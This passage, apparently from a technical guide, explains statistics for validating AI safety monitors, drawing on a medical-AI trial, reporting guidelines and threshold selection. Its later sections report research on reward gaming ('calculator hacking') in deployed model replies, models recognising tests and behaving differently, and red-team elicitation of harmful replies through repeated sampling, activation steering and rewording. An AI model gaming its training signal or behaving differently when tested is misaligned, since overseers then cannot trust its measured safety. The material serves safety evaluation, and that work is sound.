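This rule needs no correction for running two tests, because the system must pass both. If its true sensitivity is only 75%, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test, and therefore at most a 2.5% chance of passing overall, whatever happens with specificity. The same reasoning applies if specificity is the rate that is too low. If success on either endpoint had been enough, the chance of a false pass could have been almost 5%.

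The rule makes it harder for a good system to pass. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated after the trial that the trial had a 93% chance of showing adequate sensitivity and an 87% chance of showing adequate specificity. The two rates come from different people, so they are roughly independent, and the chance of passing both was about 81%. A developer who wants a monitor to have a 90% chance of passing tests of both its miss rate and its false alarm rate needs about a 95% chance on each. Harmless cases are easy to collect, so it usually makes sense to gather enough that a good monitor is almost certain to pass the false alarm test, leaving most of the remaining risk of failure in the miss rate test.

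### Missing grades and unreadable images

The main analysis excluded 73 of the 892 participants who completed the procedures. The experts had not completed a grade for 40 of them, and the system had returned "insufficient image quality" for the other 33. Excluding them could make the system look more accurate than it is if its errors were concentrated among them.

Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis on the 40 without grades, assuming the system was wrong about every one. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. They report a lower bound of 76.7% for this sensitivity, still above the 75% limit. That bound looks generous, because 80.7% corresponds to 173 detections among 214 diseased people, and a plain binomial calculation on those counts gives a lower bound of about 75%, right at the limit.

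The worst case also left out the 33 people with unreadable images, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses too would lower sensitivity to 77% and its lower bound to about 71%, which would fail. They count as misses if the clinic sends people with unreadable images home, but not if it refers them all to an eye specialist, because then nobody in this group goes undetected. Whether a monitor's unreadable replies count as misses likewise depends on how they are handled.

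### The drop from 97% in the laboratory

IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% in the clinics, whereas an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues offer three explanations. The laboratory experts had graded the same images as the system, but the trial's experts could see more of the retina, and in stereo. The clinic staff were beginners, so their photographs were probably worse. The trial also enrolled people as they came to primary care, which left less room for selecting clear cases.

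Only the last two describe worse performance in practice. The change in reference standard would have lowered measured sensitivity even if the system had detected the same patients, because the better images revealed disease that nobody could have seen in the system's own images. An AI monitor's measured miss rate can rise for the same reason if labellers switch from judging a single message to judging the full conversation.

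### The 2023 study of an altered version

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) later measured the effect of the reference standard directly. It tested a version of the system adapted to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye and captures less of the retina at lower contrast. The adapted system had its own lock, with a contract research firm holding it in escrow, and its own trial, with 626 participants at eight primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 97.3% against expert grades of the handheld images alone, but 79.6% against grades based on the full set of high-quality images. Experts reading the handheld images reached only 67.2% against those same high-quality grades.

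The limits to rule out were again 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The unit of analysis was the eye in the primary analysis and the person in a secondary one.

| Unit | Sensitivity | Lower bound | Specificity | Lower bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eyes | 79.6% | 75.1% | 88.4% | 86.1% |
| People | 81.5% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 78.4% |

The paper gives the FDA's clearance thresholds as 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Experts had agreed on these thresholds for per-person results, but the researchers applied them per eye, with margins of 5 points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity. Per-eye sensitivity was below 80% but passed because its lower bound was 0.1 points above 75%. If the criterion had been a point estimate of at least 80%, the same data would have failed per eye and passed per person. Specificity was lower per person than per eye, probably because a healthy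 person has two eyes and so two chances of a false alarm.

The 79.6% also depends heavily on the planned analysis. In the paper's worst case, which counts every unreadable eye as an error, the system detected 220 of 341 diseased eyes, or 64.5%. Among the 311 diseased eyes with readable images, the unadjusted rate was 220 of 311, or 71%. The planned analysis used resampling to give more weight to eyes with severe disease, to match the population that would use the system. Severe disease is easier to detect, so this probably explains part of the gap between 71% and 79.6%. The researchers set this adjustment in advance, but readers still need the unadjusted rate when the outcome depends on the adjustment.

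A smaller problem is the registration date. The paper describes the study as registered before it began, but dates the first enrolment to 3 March 2023 and the registration to 29 March. The delay is unlikely to have affected the results, because the company had no access to them in those weeks, but an outsider can't confirm from the registry that the criteria were set before the first patient enrolled.

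Abràmoff and colleagues defend the lower sensitivity by arguing that a cheaper camera will reach more people. They calculate that the new version finds more disease overall if at least 7% more people use it than used the old one. A similar argument could favour a less sensitive monitor that is cheap enough to run on all traffic over a better one that covers only a sample. The developer would have to state that trade-off in the release criterion beforehand. Abràmoff and colleagues describe their own calculation as post hoc in one part of the paper and prespecified in another.

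### Changing an algorithm after authorisation

The FDA calls an algorithm locked if it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* identifies the software it reviewed as IDx-DR 2.0.0 US, so the evidence is for that version. The version in the trial was locked, but FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines the new device type more broadly, as software with "an adaptive algorithm".

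A company that changes such a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to make a new submission, but it doesn't always need a new trial. According to Innolitics' *K213037*, a record of one such submission, the FDA cleared IDx-DR version 2.3 in June 2022 after a retrospective study on data from the original trial. The new version had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, almost the same as before. Reusing the trial's images saves a lot of time, but the result is as good as a confirmatory test only if nobody tuned the new version to those images.

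Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company describes the changes it expects to make, and it can later release a version that follows the plan without another submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
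- a protocol for the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Such a plan freezes the acceptance criteria and the testing method but lets the model's weights and cut-off change. A company might commit to retraining its system for each new camera and releasing the result only if it meets the original criteria on new images. Like any series of confirmatory tests, the plan also needs a limit on the number of attempts or an error budget divided among them.

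### What reporting guidelines require

Readers can discount a cut-off chosen on the test data only if the researchers disclose that choice. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* (Tustumi, 2022) gives an example from oesophageal cancer, testing whether a tumour's uptake of a tracer on a scan predicts survival. Survival did not differ significantly between patients above and below an uptake of 13.25 (p = 0.699), but it did when the cut-off was 20 (p = 0.045). A paper that reported only the second cut-off would appear to show that uptake predicts survival.

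STARD is the main guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) updated it to a list of 30 items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, item 12 covers the definition of cut-offs. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a version for AI with 18 new or modified items. Fourteen are new and four are revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol mapped to the new list. The item on cut-offs is unchanged, so researchers testing an AI system face the same requirement on cut-offs as those testing a blood marker.

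For prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, give a separate checklist of 27 items.

| Guideline | Item | What researchers have to report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | 15c | The test's cut-offs, the reasons for them, and whether they were pre-specified or exploratory |
| STARD-AI | 16c | The same for the reference standard |
| STARD-AI | 19 and 20 | How they handled indeterminate and missing results |
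| STARD-AI | 36 and 37 | The study's registration and where to find its protocol |
| TRIPOD+AI | 15 | How they identified any thresholds (development studies only) |
| TRIPOD+AI | 12f | Any updating of the model that arose from the evaluation |
| TRIPOD+AI | 18c and 18d | The protocol and registration, or a statement that there was none |

Item 16c is easy to overlook. The reference standard in the IDx-DR trial also had a cut-off, at level 35 on a standard scale of retinopathy severity. US ophthalmologists recommend a yearly check below that level and closer follow-up at or above it. If the researchers had moved this cut-off after seeing the results, both error rates would have changed even with the same system. For an AI monitor, the equivalent is the line between harmful and harmless in the labelling rules.

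Item 15 of TRIPOD+AI does not apply to studies that only evaluate an existing model, so it does not require researchers to explain how they chose a new cut-off during the evaluation. The general items on methods might still prompt them to explain it. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A study that discloses choosing its cut-off on the test data can still comply fully with either guideline.

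Filling in a checklist also does not ensure that the information exists. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, completed for a study that analyses sounds, the researchers gave a location for the item on cut-offs but left the entries for sample size, registration and protocol blank.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates an earlier tool for judging whether a study's methods were sound. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. In the evaluation part, an answer of "no" or "probably no" indicates a high risk of bias in that area of the study, such as its participants or its analysis, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied the tool. These judgements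 depend on complete reporting. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older tool because many of the studies it reviewed had not reported details such as thresholds and safeguards against leaked test data, so ratings from the new tool would mostly have reflected missing information.

### The case against a built-in cut-off

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, think that researchers fix cut-offs too readily. They object to three beliefs: that risk groups are more useful than a continuous risk estimate, that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data, and that the threshold is part of the model. In their view, researchers should first check that the estimated risks are accurate. The threshold can be set later, based on the harms and benefits of acting in a particular setting.

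Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They express the cost of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm. This is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for correctly leaving a benign tumour alone. Detecting a cancer therefore has a benefit of 95 − 15 = 80. If the estimated risks are accurate, operating is the better choice above a threshold of

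t = C_FP / (C_FP + B_TP) = 5 / (5 + 80) = 6%,

where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and B_TP the benefit of a true positive. The cost rule given earlier for alarm thresholds is the special case in which detection prevents all the harm. For many monitors it doesn't. If a reviewer sees an alarm only after the user has received a harmful reply, detection has a smaller benefit, and the threshold should be higher.

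A threshold of 31% misclassifies the fewest patients in the ADNEX data, but it misses 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the 6% threshold. Choosing it means treating a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation, which few patients or doctors would accept. Wynants and colleagues add that a threshold calculated from data will vary from sample to sample, as it did in the PHQ-9 resampling study.

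The best threshold also differs between populations. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* (2014) examined measures of heart function and found that differences in patients' average values explained almost all of the disagreement between studies' published "optimal" thresholds. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), doctors find round numbers easier to remember and apply, but patients whose values fall between the round number and the best threshold get the wrong treatment.

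Agreed thresholds can also change. In 2013 US heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a national task force later raised it. Even for the same disease, the threshold for surgery should be higher than the threshold for an extra scan. A hospital with long waiting lists may also need a higher threshold, because each false positive delays care for other patients.

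### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale, counted in true positives. With n patients and threshold t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/B_TP, the cost of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true one. At a threshold of exactly 1/17, or about 6%, it is 1/16, so 16 unnecessary operations cancel out one detected cancer.

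In the ADNEX data, 41% of the tumours were malignant, so 1,000 patients would include 410 with cancer and 590 without. At the 6% threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%, so 402 patients with cancer and 230 without it would be sent to surgery. The net benefit is 402 − 230/16, or about 387 per 1,000 patients. The table repeats the calculation for other policies, and for a hospital where the harm of an unnecessary operation is a quarter of the benefit of detecting a cancer.

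| Policy | Cancers operated on | Unnecessary operations | Net benefit per 1,000, relative cost 1/16 | Net benefit per 1,000, relative cost 1/4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operate on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate on everybody | 410 | 590 | 373 | 263 |
| Threshold 6% | 402 | 230 | 387 | 344 |
| Threshold 20% | 381 | 118 | 374 | 352 |
| Threshold 31% | 361 | 89 | 355 | 339 |

When a false positive is 1/16 as harmful as a missed case, the threshold with the fewest errors does worse than operating on everybody. When it is 1/4 as harmful, the best of these thresholds is 20%, as the formula predicts, since 0.20/0.80 = 1/4. Both hospitals use the same model, so the model alone does not determine the best threshold.

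A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. The weight given to false positives relative to true positives changes with the threshold. The model is worth using at thresholds where its curve is above both lines. Wynants and colleagues suggest choosing the range by asking people how many false positives they would accept to find one true case. For severe illness, the answers rarely imply a threshold above 50%.

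The same calculation applies to an AI monitor. In the earlier example of a service with a million daily conversations, the monitor raised 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Its net benefit is positive only if a false alarm does less than 0.9% of the harm that catching a harmful conversation prevents. Above that level, the service would be better off without the monitor.

Net benefit can be misleading if the calculation understates the harm of a false positive. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. The model had a positive net benefit across the thresholds tested, but nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk in an outside dataset survived. If doctors withdrew treatment from those patients, a false positive could be fatal, a harm the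 standard calculation did not include. The paper therefore warns against using the threshold to limit treatment.

### Freezing a cut-off that depends on costs

These arguments conflict with freezing less than they may seem to. A threshold calculated from costs does not depend on the test results, so the error rates measured at it are unbiased even if someone calculates it after the test. But a developer who has seen the sensitivity at every threshold can usually find plausible costs that favour the most flattering one. Recording the costs before the test prevents this and gives reviewers something more informative to debate than a score alone.

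Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting results for several thresholds. A confirmatory test can include several if the developer lists them beforehand. A monitor might have one threshold for sending a case to a reviewer and a higher one for blocking a reply. If the developer wants all the claims to hold simultaneously, the error budget has to cover every threshold on the list.

A trial can even leave the threshold open, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of error that holds at all thresholds at once. With 198 diseased participants and 97.5% confidence, true sensitivity at any threshold is at most 9.7 points below the measured figure. For IDx-DR, this would have lowered the guaranteed sensitivity at the locked threshold from 82% to about 78%, still above the 75% limit. In return, a clinic that weighed missed cases and false alarms differently could have found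 a guaranteed sensitivity for its own threshold. This only works if the system reports a score, and IDx-DR gave clinics only its final result.

Opinions differ on systems that act on their own. Wynants and colleagues accept that risk groups tied to fixed actions are helpful in emergencies, where nobody has time to deliberate. An AI monitor that blocks a reply within a second also leaves no time to deliberate, so someone has to choose its threshold before the case arrives. A monitor that passes cases to human reviewers could also show them the score, so they could review the most suspicious cases first.

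Deriving the threshold from costs also requires accurate probabilities, which are hard to check when harm is rare. Suppose the costs imply that a monitor should flag any conversation with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. To test whether conversations scored 1% are harmful 1% of the time, the developer needs many labelled conversations with scores near that value. A thousand of them would contain only about 10 harmful ones, and the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The error rates at a frozen threshold are easier to establish because they remain valid even if the score is not a probability.

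## Rare failures and the size of the test

If a monitor catches all 20 harmful cases in its confirmatory test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A test with few harmful cases cannot show that a monitor meets a strict release criterion, even if the monitor catches every one. Harmful cases are also usually the hardest data to collect. Several methods get more information from a small number of cases, but each replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

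### What a test without misses shows

If a monitor's true miss rate is m and the test contains n independent harmful cases, the monitor catches all of them with probability (1 − m)^n. For a miss rate of 5% and 59 cases, this is 4.8%. A monitor that misses 5% or more of harmful cases therefore has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59, so a test with no misses supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 cases the probability is 5.1%, which is just too high. Supporting a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 cases with no misses. The minimum calibration sizes for 95% assurance are also 59 and 299, because the formula is the same.

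The upper bound after a clean test is the miss rate that would produce such a result exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so the bound is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%, which is high for a routine operation.

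The 95% describes how the test performs over many uses. It is not the probability that this monitor is below the bound, because that also depends on how likely a good monitor was before the test.

If the monitor misses k cases, the exact binomial bound is the miss rate at which there would be a 5% chance of k or fewer misses.

| Harmful cases | Upper bound, no misses | Upper bound, 1 miss | Upper bound, 2 misses |
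|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |

A monitor that catches 48 of 50 harmful cases has a measured miss rate of 4%, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, so it could be missing anywhere from about 1 case in 200 to 1 in 7. The developer also has to say in advance whether the criterion uses a one-sided bound or the upper end of a two-sided interval. If the monitor catches all 59 of 59 harmful cases, the one-sided 95% bound is just under 5% and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 6.1%, so the same result could pass or fail a 5% limit depending on which is used.

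### How many misses to allow

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest cases, but it often rejects good monitors. The table compares five pass rules. Under three of them, a monitor with a 5% miss rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Harmful cases | Misses allowed | Chance of rejecting a monitor that misses 1% | Chance of passing a monitor that misses 5% | Chance of passing a monitor that misses 10% |
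|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 0 | 45% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 59 | 1 | 12% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 59 | 2 | 2% | 43% | 5.7% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |
| 124 | 2 | 13% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |

Allowing one miss in the same 59 cases quadruples the chance that a monitor with a 5% miss rate will pass. To allow one miss without weakening the test, the developer needs 93 cases, and to allow two, 124. The larger tests are also much less likely to fail a good monitor. A monitor needs a true miss rate below 0.2% to have a 90% chance of passing when no misses are allowed in 59 cases, but a rate of 0.9% is enough when two are allowed in 124.

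A zero-miss rule is also unreliable when labels are uncertain. If one of the 59 "harmful" cases is really harmless, a monitor that correctly ignores it will fail the test. The rule makes more sense when each case is very expensive, or when the developer expects the monitor to be nearly perfect.

Developers have to choose the rule before the test. Suppose a developer plans for no misses in 59 cases, sees one, and adds 34 cases to use the rule that allows one miss in 93. A monitor with a 5% miss rate then has a 7.5% chance of passing at one of the two stages. If the developer would also extend the test to 124 cases and allow two misses, the chance rises to 9.3%.

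### Rare harm and rare misses

The share of conversations with undetected harm is b × m, where b is the base rate of harm and m is the monitor's miss rate. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 10% of those, 1 conversation in a million contains undetected harm. A service where harm is five times rarer and the monitor misses half of it has the same rate. The two services are equally safe for users, but the second has a much worse monitor, which will matter if harmful requests become more common.

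Checking ordinary traffic is therefore a poor way to measure the miss rate. Suppose reviewers read a random 100,000 conversations and find no undetected harm. By the rule of three, the base rate times the miss rate (b × m) is below 0.003%. But at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a 37% chance of passing this check, because that is the chance that the sample contains no harm.

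To find 59 harmful conversations at that base rate, reviewers would have to read about 5.9 million. At a minute each, this would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, using a language model to grade replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One kind, a way of gaming the training signal that they call calculator hacking, occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. At that rate, collecting 59 examples would take about 168,000 replies. The researchers had predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above about 0.003%, the lowest rate they expected to detect. At 0.003%, collecting 59 examples would take about 2 million replies.

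These rates also come from a monitor. If the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100,000, it adds about 1 per 100,000 to every measured rate. That hardly affects a measured rate of 35 per 100,000, but it would account for half of a measured rate of 2. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their figures as the results of a fixed but possibly imperfect measurement procedure.

### Staged and synthetic cases

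Most developers instead write harmful cases, generate them with a language model, or pay people to attack the system. They can produce hundreds of cases this way, usually with known labels, and can include harms that have never occurred in real use. However, the mix of cases may not match what the monitor will process once deployed.

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of blatant requests and 30% of subtle ones. On a test set that is 90% blatant, its miss rate is 4.8%. If half the harmful requests in real use are subtle, its miss rate there is 16%. Adding more test cases with the same mix would only make the 4.8% estimate more precise. Reporting the two rates separately is more useful, because the developer can recombine them after learning more about the real mix.

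Williams and colleagues write that ordinary safety evaluations may cover too few uses, that they favour prompts chosen for being difficult, and that the model may recognise them as tests and behave differently. As an alternative, they took real conversations from an earlier model's deployment and had the new model write the next reply. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half after release, this simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. On the same categories, a set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time.

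The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming every rate would match the previous model's. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved. A monitor's developer can use the method to estimate how common harm will be, but not to collect many harmful cases, because harm is about as rare in the simulation as in the traffic it imitates.

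### How much evidence a clean result carries

A confidence bound shows which miss rates a result rules out, while a likelihood ratio shows how far the result should change someone's mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, preprint, July 2026) uses likelihood ratios to work out what a safety test of a given size can establish. The paper covers tests that try to get harmful replies from a model, but the same calculation works for a monitor, with misses in place of harmful replies.

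Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. After n prompts with no harmful reply, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

If the ratio is 1, the result is equally likely under both hypotheses and provides no evidence for either. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly a clean result favours the lower rate. The next table applies the formula to AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, assuming each hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true.

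| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Remaining probability of the elevated rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |

So the same clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost none against 0.1%. The evidence against 0.1% stays weak even if the alternative is a system that never fails, rather than one with a similar harm rate. The ratio then falls only to 0.59, because a system with a 0.1% harm rate has a 59% chance of producing no harmful reply in 520 prompts.

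Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can halve the odds that the rate is elevated only if the elevated rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends in the preprint relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

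How small the ratio needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Comparing two systems is even harder. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%.

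One harmful reply in 520 can be more or less informative than none. When the elevated rate is 0.1%, a single failure gives a ratio of 1.54, which is further from 1 in relative terms than the 0.77 of a clean result. When it is 0.01%, the failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, measured on a logarithmic scale. The two are equal at a rate of about

ln 2 / n,

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below this rate one failure outweighs a clean sheet, and above it the clean sheet carries more evidence.

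Kaur reports that at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. But both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate, because a system with a 1% harm rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts. The two results favour different hypotheses only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. A developer also shouldn't use the average to excuse a very serious failure. If the claim is that a system cannot produce a certain output, one reproducible example refutes it, and hundreds of clean prompts barely support it.

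### Attacks that tell good systems from bad ones

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent failed attacks, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. Kaur gives illustrative values:

| Succeeds against an unsafe system | Succeeds against an acceptable system | Likelihood ratio after one failed attack |
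|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

All three attacks have the same success rate against unsafe systems, but only the first distinguishes unsafe systems well from acceptable ones. When the elevated harm rate is 0.1%, one failure of that attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. The third attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, so its failure provides no evidence. A report that gives only the success rate against unsafe systems omits the rate against acceptable ones, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

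For a monitor, this means trying each attack on a deliberately weak monitor and on one that the developer already considers acceptable. The first comparison is fairly easy to arrange, but the second is harder because someone has to establish that the monitor is acceptable before using it to judge the attack. The unit of analysis is the whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 requests, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt, and counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

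Kaur's conclusions assume independent trials, a fixed rule for scoring harm and test prompts that represent real use. The harm rates are assumed operating points, and Kaur invented the attack success rates to illustrate the formula. A stricter scoring rule would count more replies as harmful, which could raise the rate of a type of harm enough for a benchmark to test it. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check, but it is harder to know whether a particular test meets the assumptions.

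### Sampling where failures are likely

A developer can look for failures where they are most likely and then correct for having done so. The simplest correction counts each failure that reviewers find as one divided by its probability of selection, so a failure with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 failures.

On one day, the service in the earlier example has 9 true alarms and 998,991 unflagged conversations. A second classifier picks out the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations, and reviewers read all of them. They also read a random 10,000 of the rest, about 1 in 99. If they find one harmful conversation among the suspicious ones and none in the random sample, the estimated miss rate is 1 in 10. If they also found one in the random sample, it would count as 99, and the estimate would rise to 100 in 109, or 92%. The method works well when the second classifier finds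 nearly everything the monitor misses. Otherwise, a few heavily weighted cases determine the estimate. The binomial bounds given earlier don't apply to weighted cases.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a language model's replies to one prompt. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone asks often enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once when they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

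To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. They sampled replies x from this version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where k is the number of samples, h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the reply under the original and unsafe models. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times likelier to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

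A monitor's developer could run the monitor on these harmful replies and use the same weights to estimate its miss rate on harmful replies from the original model. This requires access to the model's parameters and an accurate judge of harm. An accurate estimate for one wording of a request can also be a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about 1 in a million to 19%.

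Other methods also search over prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs are likely to cause errors, samples more of them and reweights the results. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produce the most extreme replies and generating similar ones. If each of three stages keeps the top 10%, the final prompts represent 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of the original distribution.

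The staged method needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive replies. However, its prompts come from random points in another model's space of word representations, so they don't resemble what users type. Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Reweighting preserves the developer's starting distribution, whether or not it is realistic.

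### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Extrapolation can extend an estimate to failures too rare to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 can look safe every time someone tries it. The researchers used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment.

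Their method takes the ten highest values and transforms each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. When they do, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Repeating that reduction for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

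Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific answer as a stand-in for any harmful answer, because sampling full replies took too much computation.

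A developer could try something similar with a monitor's scores on harmful cases. If the monitor catches all 200, the ten lowest scores still show how close it came to missing some. If the tail of low scores is smooth, it might give a rough forecast of the miss rate, but none of these studies tested this. The forecast would fail for a new kind of harm that the monitor scores near zero, because those cases would not lie on the measured tail. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

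### Prior evidence and its limits

Bayesian methods let a developer count evidence from before the test. If every miss rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, 58 clean cases give a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 5%. If earlier evidence is worth 30 clean cases, another 28 are enough. That evidence might come from a previous version of the monitor, but reviewers have to accept that the two versions are similar enough. Results on development data would make a poor prior because selection makes them look too good.

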